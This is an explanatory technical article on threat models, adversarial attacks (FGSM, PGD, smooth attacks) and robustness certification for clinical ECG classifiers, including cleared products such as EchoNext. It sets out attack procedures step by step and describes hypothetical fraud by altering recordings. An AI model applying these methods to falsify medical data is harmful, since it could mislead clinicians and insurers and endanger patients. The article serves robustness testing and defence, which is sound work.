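# Perturbation threat models for testing clinical ECG classifiers

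## ECG classifiers and the parts of a threat model

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. An ECG classifier is a program that labels these recordings, for example as "atrial fibrillation" or "suspected structural heart disease". Many of these programs are deep neural networks, and they can return a different label after a change to the recording that a cardiologist would ignore. A robustness test checks for such failures, but only among the changes its designers chose to include. A threat model specifies which changes count, who or what causes them, and what the correct label is afterwards.

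### The recording

Each lead of an ECG is a voltage, in millivolts, plotted against time. A standard clinical recording has twelve leads, six from electrodes on the limbs (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) and six from electrodes on the chest (V1 to V6), and each shows the same heartbeats from a different angle. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) released 21,837 such recordings; the current version has 21,799, according to *ECG-image-database*. Each recording lasts ten seconds and is sampled 500 times a second (500 Hz), with a resolution of one microvolt. The input x is therefore a list of 12 × 10 × 500 = 60,000 numbers. A perturbation δ is another list of 60,000 numbers, and the classifier receives the sum, x + δ.

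Only some lists of 60,000 numbers could be a patient's ECG. The machines behind PTB-XL sampled at 400 Hz, and the signals were resampled to 500 Hz. Any two of leads I, II and III also determine the other four limb leads arithmetically. Someone who edits a stored file can violate both constraints, but interference at the electrodes cannot.

A normal beat starts with the P wave, a low bump as the upper chambers of the heart (the atria) activate. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike that is often a millivolt or more, follows as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate. The ST segment, normally close to flat, and the T wave follow as the ventricles recover. People reading ECGs use the timing as well as the shapes. A table in *ABMA*, a paper on classifying abnormal rhythms, links irregular gaps between beats to atrial fibrillation, wide QRS complexes to rhythms that start in the ventricles,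 and a raised or lowered ST segment to abnormal recovery. ST elevation of a tenth or two of a millivolt can be enough to signal a heart attack, so a perturbation much smaller than the QRS complex can still be as large as the feature a diagnosis depends on.

### Three tasks that need different tests

Rhythm classification is the easiest task to check by eye. In atrial fibrillation the atria quiver, the P waves disappear and the beats come irregularly, and one lead is often enough to show it. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses a classifier that sorts single-lead strips of roughly 9 to 60 seconds into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm and noise. Software from the company Eko also reports atrial fibrillation when an ECG accompanies a recording of heart sounds, according to a US regulatory record reproduced by Innolitics. Rhythm shows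 in coarse features spread over the whole strip, and Han and colleagues point out that such features change little under small perturbations. If a perturbation leaves the timing of the beats unchanged and the P waves intact, the right answer presumably stays the same.

Heart attacks are harder, because the evidence is the shape of specific parts of the waveform in specific leads. PTB-XL has separate labels for rhythm, waveform form and diagnosis, and the diagnostic groups include myocardial infarction (heart attack) and ST/T change. These labels come from written reports on the trace. Cardiologists wrote about two thirds of the initial reports, and the ECG machine's software produced 31%. The dataset also attaches likelihoods to diagnostic statements, down to 15% for wording such as "cannot be excluded". The label is therefore an interpretation of the waveform, and sometimes a tentative one.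 A perturbation that raises the ST segment by 0.2 millivolts may change what a competent reader should report, even though the patient's arteries haven't changed.

The remaining task is to detect disease that cardiologists do not ordinarily diagnose from an ECG. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a 2026 review, covers models for structural disorders that normally need an ultrasound scan of the heart (echocardiography), magnetic resonance imaging or a disease-specific test to confirm. Targets include low ejection fraction, where the left ventricle pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat, and pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

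In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared EchoNext, from Pathwai, which reads a 12-lead ECG and notifies the clinician when it detects signs of structural heart disease. The FDA (2026) clearance summary describes a validation on 102,219 patients at four health systems, with cardiologists' readings of echocardiograms as the ground truth. EchoNext flagged 73.7% of the patients with disease (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 75.2% of those without (its specificity). The summary also lists software verification, cybersecurity testing and a usability study with 15 participants, but no test of whether small changes to the waveform change the notification.

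Anumana's algorithm for pulmonary hypertension received clearance in March 2026 with similar figures, 73.0% sensitivity and 74.4% specificity on 21,066 patient records. According to the FDA (2026) summary, a patient in the development data counted as having the disease if a catheter in the right side of the heart showed a mean pulmonary artery pressure above 20 mmHg. Where catheterization could not determine this, a high enough blood-flow velocity on echocardiography was used instead. In August, Hodson (2026) reported a clearance for a third product, Tempus ECG-PH, which gives a yes-or-no output for the same pressure threshold in patients aged 40 or over with symptoms such as breathlessness.

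Cardiologists can detect some of these diseases from the trace. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* reports that, in a comparison on 3,200 ECG reviews, EchoNext identified 77% of structural heart disease, cardiologists alone 64%, and cardiologists with its help 69%. (The hospital helped to develop EchoNext and has invested in the company.) But cardiologists cannot point to the feature the network uses, which makes robustness hard to test. Editing a file does not change the pressure in a patient's lungs, so the label looks more likely to stay correct here than in any other task. Yet nobody can look at the perturbed trace and confirm that the evidence of disease is still in it. If the perturbation has removed that evidence, a changed output should hardly count as a classifier failure.

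### What a threat model has to state

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide a threat model into an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. A threat model for ECGs needs slightly more parts, because much of what goes wrong with ECGs involves no attacker.

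The first part of a threat model is the cause of the perturbation. ECG signals are disturbed when patients move, electrodes come loose or mains wiring adds hum. A technical expert marked baseline drift, hum, bursts of noise and electrode problems in PTB-XL, and about 23% of the recordings fell short of the highest quality grade. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* notes that this kind of noise misleads clinicians as well as algorithms.

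Fraud is one possible motive for altering a classifier's input. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), writing about medical images in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before paying for some diagnoses, which would give providers a reason to alter the input. A company running a drug trial could have a similar reason if software measured the outcome. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) apply the argument to ECGs. They describe a cardiologist who alters recordings to get past an insurer's checks and a hacker who intercepts recordings on their way to a cloud service. These scenarios are plausible but hypothetical.

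The cause of a perturbation also determines which errors matter. Someone inflating a bill wants the classifier to report disease that isn't there. Han and colleagues altered atrial fibrillation ECGs so that they were classified as normal, because a missed diagnosis can leave a patient at risk of stroke. Noise isn't aimed at either kind of error, although it may still cause one more often than the other.

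A threat model also specifies where the perturbation enters the signal's path. The signal passes from electrode to cable to the recording device, which filters it and stores it in a file that may go to another program or to the cloud. Chen and colleagues describe device filters that remove slow drift below 0.05 Hz and mains hum at 50 or 60 Hz. These filters may remove a perturbation that enters before them, including one injected deliberately as a physical signal, but they don't affect changes made to the stored file. Some classifiers already receive ECGs through other systems. Anumana's algorithm takes its waveform from other companies' software, after automated checks for the wrong filter settings, short duration or excessive noise, and clinicians can submit ECGs to EchoNext through OpenEvidence, an online platform.

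The ECG signal is processed further after the file arrives. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released model with the same architecture as EchoNext. Before running the model, they reduced the signal from 500 to 250 Hz, removed baseline wander, clipped extreme values and rescaled each lead. They also supplied age, sex and five ECG measurements, such as heart rate and QRS duration. A perturbation of 0.1 mV in the file therefore has a different value when it reaches the network, and part of it may have been removed. If an intruder alters the waveform but not the stored measurements, the model receives an altered waveform alongside measurements of the original. A test report that gives a perturbation's size but not the stage at which it applies is nearly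 impossible to interpret.

Knowledge of the model matters only when somebody is trying to cause the error. A white-box attacker has the network and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the attacker knows everything about how the system works, following the principle from cryptography that a design will not stay secret. This does not seem far-fetched for ECG software, since anyone can download EchoNext-Mini and practice attacks on it, and perturbations built against a substitute model sometimes fool the original. Whether they would fool the cleared product would have to be tested separately.

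The perturbation set, S(x), is the collection of changes allowed for a recording x. The most common choice is a norm-bounded set, which contains every change δ whose size is at most ε. Under the L∞ norm, size means the largest change to any single sample, so ε = 0.1 mV allows a change of up to 0.1 mV at each of the 60,000 samples. This set includes random-looking noise, but also a 0.1 mV rise in every ST segment, which might matter to a cardiologist. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded sets match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise enough to measure against. Other sets allow only changes shaped like real ECG signals, and some threat models replace the set with a probability distribution over noise.

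The last part of the threat model is the assumption about the correct label, which is the part that test reports most easily leave unstated. Under the usual definition, an altered input counts as an error if the change is small and the output is wrong. This assumes that small changes do not alter the true class. Han and colleagues checked this assumption for rhythm by asking two specialists whether original and altered strips belonged to the same class. No such check is available for pulmonary hypertension. Finlayson and colleagues add that specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so an attacker who picks those cases can pass off a wrong output as a difference of opinion.

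Changing any of these parts changes what the result means. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that attack success rates under different threat models or objectives are not directly comparable.

### Testing, attacking and certifying

Testing, in the narrow sense, means drawing perturbations from some source, such as a library of recorded muscle noise, and counting how often the classifier errs. This gives a fair estimate of the average error under that noise, but it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

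An attack searches the perturbation set for a δ that causes an error, usually by following the network's gradients, which show how each sample pushes the output up or down. One success proves that the classifier is not robust on that recording. A failed attack proves much less, since a better one may exist, and Carlini and colleagues cite many published defences that other researchers soon broke. Similarly, Han and colleagues note that training on known attacks protects only against the methods used. Tests and attacks measure empirical robustness, which is the classifier's performance under the perturbations tried.

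Certifying means proving that no allowed perturbation changes the output. For a classifier f and a recording x, the certificate reads

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in S(x).

Some certificates are absolute, and others hold at a stated confidence because the proof relies on random sampling. Both kinds cover perturbations in S(x) that nobody has tried, but not perturbations outside it, and neither kind shows that f(x) was right to begin with. EchoNext missed 26.3% of the 35,548 patients with structural heart disease in its validation, roughly 9,300 people. Certificates for those patients' recordings would guarantee only that EchoNext would still miss them under any perturbation in S(x).

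A certificate of this form belongs to one recording, and the next patient needs a new one. Some patients will always lack one, because a yes-or-no output needs a threshold and people whose scores fall close to it can flip under a tiny change. A guarantee for a population is a different kind of statement. It bounds an average over patients, for instance the expected worst-case error

E[ max over δ in S(x) of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

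where y is the correct label, L is the penalty for a wrong answer and the average runs over recordings drawn from some population. Such a bound can hold while particular patients have no protection at all.

It also depends on the population staying the same. Otabor and colleagues applied EchoNext-Mini, without retraining, to 45,878 patients from a different hospital. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with disease scores higher than one without, was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the model's own benchmark. The recordings had not been perturbed, but the patients, the recording conditions and some of the label definitions were different. Certifying every recording in the benchmark would not have predicted the drop.

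If a maker reports that its ECG classifier has passed a robustness test, what has it shown, about which changes, and for which patients?

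## Attacks and certificates for norm-bounded perturbations

Most published robustness results for ECG classifiers use a norm-bounded perturbation set because a single number, ε, describes it. But ε means little without the norm, the unit and the stage in the signal's path where the perturbation is applied, and ECG papers often omit one of these.

### Two balls, measured in millivolts

A perturbation of a standard 12-lead recording changes d = 60,000 samples by amounts δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_d. Its L∞ and L2 sizes are

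‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).

The L∞ ball of radius ε is the set of all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and the L2 ball is the set with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. Both norms are in millivolts if the signal is.

Unlike the L∞ size, the L2 size of a perturbation depends on how many samples it changes. A 0.1 mV spike on a single sample has size 0.1 mV under both norms. Shifting all 60,000 samples by 0.1 mV leaves the L∞ size at 0.1 mV but raises the L2 size to 0.1 × √60,000 ≈ 24.5 mV. An L2 size of several millivolts therefore doesn't mean that any part of the trace moved that much. The L2 size also depends on the sampling rate. At 250 Hz instead of 500 Hz, the same perturbation has half as many samples, so its L2 size is smaller by a factor of √2.

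Normalizing an ECG changes the voltage that a given ε represents. Suppose the software divides each lead by its largest absolute value, so that everything lies between −1 and 1, and the test uses an L∞ ball with ε = 0.01. This allows a change of up to 20 µV in a chest lead that peaks at 2 mV, but only 5 µV in a limb lead that peaks at 0.5 mV. These voltages also vary between patients, because their leads have different peaks. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, attacked classifiers on two datasets, with ε from 10 to 100 on one and from 0.025 to 0.175 on the other. They had scaled the second dataset's leads to between −1 and 1 but kept Han and colleagues' scaling for the first, so readers can't tell from the ε values alone which attacks were stronger.

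Filtering has a different effect because it removes some perturbations entirely. If the ball applies to the stored file and the software then filters out slow drift, that drift never reaches the network and can't change its output. If the ball applies after the filter, it includes slow drifts that could never reach the network. A tester can convert between the two threat models when the filter is fixed and linear. If the filter increases no perturbation's L2 norm by more than a factor G, a guarantee of radius R at the network's input implies one of at least R/G for the file. A filter that only weakens frequencies has G ≤ 1 in the L2 norm, but G can exceed 1 in the L∞ norm because sharp filters overshoot. Dividing by the recording's own peak has no such fixed factor, because a perturbation that raises the peak also shrinks everything else.

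### How FGSM and PGD search the ball

An attack needs a quantity to push on, usually the loss L(f(x), y), which is large when the classifier f gives the correct label y a low probability. The gradient g of the loss has one entry per sample, which measures how fast the loss rises as that sample's voltage rises. For a small perturbation, the loss increases by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d. In an L∞ ball each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε, so the best choice is to push every sample by the full ε in the direction of its gradient:

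δ = ε · sign(g).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient calculation, and it works well on long inputs because the small changes to each input value add up. If all 60,000 gradient entries had the same magnitude, FGSM would raise the loss by about √60,000 ≈ 245 times the typical effect of adding or subtracting ε at random. Testing with random noise of the same size would therefore reveal very little about the effect of this attack.

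FGSM relies on the loss being nearly a straight line across the whole ball, and often it isn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each:

1. Start from x plus a random perturbation inside the ball.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every sample by a small step α, often ε/10, in the direction of its gradient's sign.
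4. Pull back any sample that is now more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 10 to 100 times, and perhaps start again from another random point.

In the L2 version, step 3 moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and step 4 shrinks the whole perturbation if its L2 size exceeds ε. Eriksson, Schön and Ribeiro (2024), in *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram*, used a variant called APGD, which adjusts the step size during the attack. They trained a network on PTB-XL to detect atrial fibrillation and attacked it with ε = 0.01 (they give no unit). In their example, the attack changed the network's output from normal to atrial fibrillation, both with a probability above 0.99.

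PGD perturbations tend to look like small square waves, which hearts don't produce, so ECG researchers also developed a smooth attack.

The standard defence, adversarial training, runs an attack during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked recordings correctly. It aims to minimize the worst-case error, averaged over the training recordings. Nobody can calculate the worst case for a large network, so adversarial training uses PGD to estimate it.

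### What attacks have done to ECG classifiers

Wiedeman and Wang used PhysioNet 2017, which has single-lead strips in four classes, and CPSC 2018, which has 12-lead recordings in nine. Each of their classifiers averaged the outputs of an ensemble of three networks, and they ran PGD for 20 steps. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, tested CASLCNet, an adversarially trained network, on CPSC 2018 and on single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, with 100 PGD steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, and ε as printed in the papers.

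| Dataset | Classifier | No attack | Smaller PGD attack | Larger PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2017 | Ordinary ensemble | 83.8 | 66.8 (ε = 10) | 2.8 (ε = 50) |
| PhysioNet 2017 | Adversarially trained ensemble | 83.4 | 78.6 (ε = 10) | 53.3 (ε = 50) |
| CPSC 2018 | Ordinary ensemble | 80.3 | 33.0 (ε = 0.025) | 13.5 (ε = 0.05) |
| CPSC 2018 | Adversarially trained ensemble | 58.4 | 40.4 (ε = 0.025) | 21.8 (ε = 0.05) |
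| CPSC 2018 | CASLCNet | 84.9 | 84.9 (ε = 0.01) | 74.7 (ε = 0.1) |
| MIT-BIH | CASLCNet | 92.4 | 85.3 (ε = 0.1) | 23.2 (ε = 0.3) |

Ordinary training gives hardly any protection beyond the smallest attacks. Adversarial training helps, but on the 12-lead data it raised accuracy by only about 7 points at ε = 0.025 and lowered it by 22 points on unaltered recordings, which would be nearly all recordings in a clinic. Wiedeman and Wang suggest that longer inputs need much larger networks and more training to fit a decision boundary that is both accurate and robust.

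*Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG* (2020) found that adversarial training made a network robust only around the ε used in training. It also warns that too large an ε can push a recording across the best boundary between the classes, so that the network learns from a wrong label. *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that on CPSC 2018 the perturbations became visible above ε = 0.01, and that the defences it tested deteriorated sharply from about the same value.

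CASLCNet's unusually high accuracy under PGD overstates its robustness. PGD did not reduce its accuracy at ε = 0.01, and at ε = 0.1 its accuracy was still 74.7%. But Chen, Si and colleagues also tried MI-FGSM, which repeats FGSM and keeps a running average of past gradients. At ε = 0.01, MI-FGSM cut accuracy on CPSC 2018 to 61.3%, which is 106 more errors on the 450 test recordings than under PGD at the same ε. Since the ball of radius 0.1 contains the ball of radius 0.01, worst-case accuracy at ε = 0.1 can't be higher than 61.3% either.

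The result under plain FGSM should also have raised suspicion, because accuracy on CPSC 2018 rose from 84.9% to 86.7%. Leaving the recordings unchanged would have been a better attack, so FGSM was a poor search for harmful perturbations. The network's design may be the cause. Each neuron in its final layers outputs the largest difference between its inputs and a set of stored values, so only one input at a time has a gradient for the attack to follow. If this is the cause, the network is harder to attack with gradients but not necessarily harder to fool by other means.

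Summary scores can also hide large drops in accuracy under stronger attacks. The paper's headline result for MIT-BIH is a robust accuracy of 91.03% under PGD, but accuracy was 53.3% at ε = 0.2 and 23.2% at ε = 0.3. The headline figure works out to the geometric mean of the accuracy without attack and the average accuracy up to ε = 0.1, so it excludes those two results.

In *ECG-ATK-GAN*, Hossain, Kamran and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on MIT-BIH beats altered by six kinds of attack and tested it on the same six. It scored 98.4% under PGD with ε = 0.01 but 71.9% under HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's predicted label. They attribute the drop to heavy noise in the HopSkipJump signals, and they may well be right, since they state no ε for that attack. If so, the 71.9% score does not measure robustness within the 0.01 ball, and comparing it with the PGD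 score means little.

Each attack therefore gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Adding attacks can lower this limit but not raise it, and the fair way to combine them is to count a recording as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. A certificate gives a lower limit, because a recording that is both correctly classified and certified will stay correctly classified under any attack in the ball. Worst-case accuracy lies between the two limits. The networks in the table have only an upper limit.

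### Bounding every perturbation at once

Exact certification methods determine whether any perturbation in the ball changes the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (individual neuron outputs). Conservative methods are faster but may fail to certify a robust recording.

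Interval bound propagation is the simplest conservative method. It replaces each sample with a range, from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and pushes the ranges through the network. A neuron that calculates w·x + b can then output anything between

w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁ and w·x + b + ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The ranges that leave one layer enter the next. If the lowest possible score for the predicted label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no perturbation in the L∞ ball can change the answer.

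The ranges from interval arithmetic can be too wide because the method doesn't track how neurons depend on the same inputs. Suppose two neurons both output x₁ and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2ε to 2ε. Linear bounds avoid this by storing each neuron's limits as linear functions of the input, so that shared terms cancel. They still approximate any neuron that could be either on or off, and the errors accumulate with depth.

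Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, used bounds of this kind to produce one of the few certificates for ECG classifiers. They removed as many of a trained network's weights as they could without changing its answers on a validation set, because sparser networks give tighter bounds. On MIT-BIH they trained a separate network for each of 14 patients to tell normal beats from abnormal ones, and tried to certify L∞ balls of up to 0.2, again without a unit. The sparse networks had an average accuracy of 92.0%, against 91.5% for the originals, and had up to 34 times as many certified beats. (A ratio that large presumably means that the originals had almost none at that ε.)

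These tiny networks each take 320 samples, less than a second of signal, and have three convolutional filters and a layer of 40 neurons. Baninajjar and colleagues showed that certification quickly gets harder as networks grow. On images of handwritten digits, at a perturbation of 0.01, one tool certified 85% of images for an ordinary network with two layers of 100 neurons, but 22.5% for one with eight layers of 200. A 12-lead recording has nearly 190 times as many samples as one of their 320-sample heartbeats, and the networks that read it are usually far deeper.

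Lipschitz bounds offer a simple way to certify a prediction. A network has Lipschitz constant K if no output score can change by more than K‖δ‖ when the input changes by δ. If the top score leads the runner-up by a margin m, a perturbation smaller than m/(2K) can't change the label, because the top score can fall by at most K‖δ‖ and the runner-up can rise by at most the same amount. Finding a small K is difficult. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid but loose bound. For example, ten layers that might each double a change give K = 1,024, even if no real perturbation grows nearly that much.

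CASLCNet's final layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the L∞ norm by construction, which could certify robustness to perturbations of the features that enter them. But the ordinary layers that turn an ECG into those features have no such bound, so the constant doesn't guarantee robustness to perturbations of the ECG itself. Chen, Si and colleagues report no certificate.

### Randomized smoothing

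Randomized smoothing scales better because it uses only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify a recording x, g adds noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and is independent for each sample.

Suppose that f labels at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x as class A. An attacker moves the recording to x + δ, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Since the old and new clouds overlap, A's share can't fall arbitrarily fast. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and that A's share then falls to

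Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The share stays above one half, and A keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This bound covers the case where all the votes that A doesn't get go to a single other class. If no other class has a share above p_B, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which can be larger. The proof needs no assumptions about f, so it covers networks of any size. The bound can't be improved without knowing more about f, because for any perturbation larger than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its prediction. The certified set is therefore exactly an L2 ball.

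A tester has to estimate p_A. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh copies to calculate a lower confidence bound on its share. If the bound is above one half, the tester uses it as p_A in the formula; otherwise the procedure abstains. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 recordings might produce up to about ten false certificates.

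The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the confidence bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/n), so the radius can be at most about 1.5σ for 100 copies, 2.5σ for 1,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. On 2019 hardware, certifying one photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. Classifying one without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%.

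Abstention may suit ECG software, which could pass the recording to a cardiologist, but a test report has to count it as a separate outcome. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation slightly smaller than R can force an abstention by bringing the vote close to a tie, without changing the majority label. An attacker could therefore overload a clinic with unread ECGs using only perturbations inside the certified radius.

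Many ECGs need several labels at once, such as atrial fibrillation and ST depression. The attack results above on CPSC 2018 don't cover this case, because Wiedeman and Wang dropped the recordings with more than one label, as did Chen, Si and colleagues. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) deals with a similar problem in images, where a network labels many pixels at once. For an ECG, the simplest approach is to hold a separate yes-or-no vote on each label, with its own radius, and to abstain on some labels while answering others. The chances of error add up, so 20 labels with a joint confidence of 99.9% need 99.995% each. This lowers the cap on the radius for 100,000 copies only slightly, from 3.8σ to 3.7σ. Voting on the whole combination of labels shrinks the radius more. If 20 labels each win 99% of the votes and their errors are independent, the full combination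 wins only 82%, and the radius falls from 2.33σ to 0.91σ.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original f. A manufacturer that smoothed a cleared product would have a new, slower classifier with different sensitivity and specificity, and would have to validate it again. Smoothing can also greatly reduce accuracy. On photographs, the version of g that did best at a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and the version that did best at a radius of 3.0 classified only 44% correctly.

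### What a certified radius covers on a 60,000-sample ECG

For σ = 0.1 mV and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and the certified radius is R ≈ 0.233 mV. This is an L2 radius over the whole recording, so it is not directly comparable to the amplitude of a QRS complex, which is about a millivolt. A perturbation spread evenly over the recording's 60,000 samples can change each one by at most 0.233/√60,000 mV, or about 0.95 µV. PTB-XL stores voltages in steps of 1 µV, so changing every sample by one step already exceeds the certified radius.

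The perturbations that matter in a clinic are much larger. Suppose that the baseline of every lead wanders as a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.1 mV. The root mean square of a sine wave is its amplitude divided by √2, so the L2 size is 0.1 × √(60,000/2) ≈ 17.3 mV, about 74 times the radius. (Only an edit to the file could add the same wander to all six limb leads, but a physically possible version would be of similar size.)

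Suppose the ST segment rises by 0.1 mV in two chest leads. With 12 beats in ten seconds and 40 samples per ST segment, 960 samples change, so the L2 size is 0.1 × √960 ≈ 3.1 mV, still 13 times the radius. Even starting the recording one sample (2 ms) later changes the signal by more than the radius. If each QRS complex rises 1 mV in 20 ms and falls as quickly, the delay changes about 20 samples per beat by 0.1 mV in each of the 12 leads, giving an L2 size of about 5.4 mV.

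| Perturbation | L∞ size (mV) | L2 size (mV) | In the certificate (L2, 0.233 mV)? | In an L∞ ball of 0.1 mV? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mV spike on one sample | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| 1 µV on every sample | 0.001 | 0.245 | No | Yes |
| 0.1 mV ST elevation, two leads | 0.1 | 3.1 | No | Yes |
| Delay of one sample | 0.1 | 5.4 | No | Yes |
| 0.1 mV baseline wander, all leads | 0.1 | 17.3 | No | Yes |

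An L∞ ball of 0.1 mV contains both the baseline wander and the ST elevation. A classifier should ignore the wander, but one meant to detect heart attacks may need to respond to the ST elevation, and a certificate for the whole ball would prove that it doesn't.

More noise would give a larger radius. At p_A = 0.99, covering the ST elevation would take σ ≈ 1.3 mV, and covering the wander would take σ ≈ 7.4 mV, several times the height of a typical QRS complex. Cohen and colleagues argue that high-resolution images tolerate more noise than small ones, and the same should hold to some extent for densely sampled ECGs, because a network can average the noise over neighbouring samples. The ST elevation has a firmer limit, however. If two recordings 3.1 mV apart are to receive different labels, their certified balls can't overlap, so their radii can add up to at most 3.1 mV, whatever the value of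 σ.

Certification is more promising for the wander, because the noise need not be the same in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing methods with asymmetric noise, which certify regions that extend further in some directions than in others. If the random noise includes a sine wave with the wander's frequency and phase and a random amplitude, then by the same formula, an amplitude with a standard deviation of only 0.043 mV would be enough to certify wander of up to 0.1 mV at p_A = 0.99. Such noise would hardly obscure the beats, but choosing it requires knowing the shape of the perturbation beforehand.

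### Do certificates make a classifier secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet make a model secure and may amount to security theater, mainly because a deployed system can't use a certificate to determine whether the label is correct or the input genuine. If an attacker has already altered an ECG so that it is misclassified, the altered ECG can still receive a certificate, which then applies to the wrong label. Even a classifier that gives every patient the same label can certify every recording. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a deployed system gets reliable information only when a certificate is absent.

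They add that certificates may help an attacker by showing where not to search. Papers also seldom give users enough information to choose between methods. Interval bounds typically need a single pass but a lot of memory. Smoothing needs many passes, which can run in parallel. Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing but often certify smaller radii.

The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier code for certifying one family of networks was unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. They wrote a replacement and proved the code itself correct. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructed a simple classifier for which rounding errors lead to false smoothing certificates, and proposed a correction.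 Such defects can be fixed, so they are problems with particular programs more than with certification itself.

Even a sound certificate may not guarantee that a model will perform its task under perturbation. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) studied neural interfaces, which turn recorded nervous-system activity into commands. It compared PGD attacks on the task with conservative checks on how far a model's output can move, and found that a model could pass the check and still fail at the task.

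One reply is that partial protection is better than none, but Cullen and colleagues answer that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other safeguards. A better reply is that their main objection is much weaker for testing before release. Testers then have unaltered recordings with reference labels, so they can count only the recordings that are both correctly classified and certified. A classifier that gives everyone the same label scores badly on this count, and no attacked recording can be mistaken for a genuine one. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest adversarial example when the true class is known. Their objection still applies in the clinic, where nobody knows the right label for a new ECG.

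The reply doesn't address the choice of norm. Cullen and colleagues show that an L2 certificate of radius R protects against L∞ attacks only up to R/√d, which is 0.95 µV for the ECG above. An intruder with access to the file could add or subtract 2 µV at every sample, a change that no cardiologist would see and that the certificate wouldn't cover.

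## Perturbations shaped like real ECG signals

Norm balls contain shapes that neither a heart nor a loose electrode would produce, and they leave out some harmless changes, such as a slight delay, unless ε is large. Researchers have therefore proposed perturbation sets that follow the shape of the signal. An existing certificate for a norm ball covers the sets that lie inside that ball, but not those that extend beyond it.

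### The smooth attack

Ordinary PGD produces square waves because it uses only the sign of the gradient. The perturbation tends to end up at the same height on neighbouring samples whose gradients share a sign, and it can jump by 2ε between neighbours where the sign flips. Han and colleagues judged these shapes physiologically implausible, and the specialists they consulted could usually spot them.

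In their smooth attack, the attacker chooses a list θ with one number per sample, and the recording changes by a locally averaged version of it:

δ = (1/m) Σᵢ θ ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ), with |θₙ| ≤ ε for every sample n.

K(s, σ) is a Gaussian kernel, a list of s weights that follow a bell curve of width σ and add up to 1. The operation ⊛ replaces each value of θ with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Han and colleagues used five kernels (m = 5), each 5 to 19 samples long, or about 17 to 63 ms at their dataset's 300 Hz. They ran 20 steps of ordinary PGD to get a starting θ, then updated θ directly for 40 more steps, clipping it at ε each time. They set ε to 10, presumably in microvolts, since *SCAR* (2025) gives 10 µV as an example of the usual limit.

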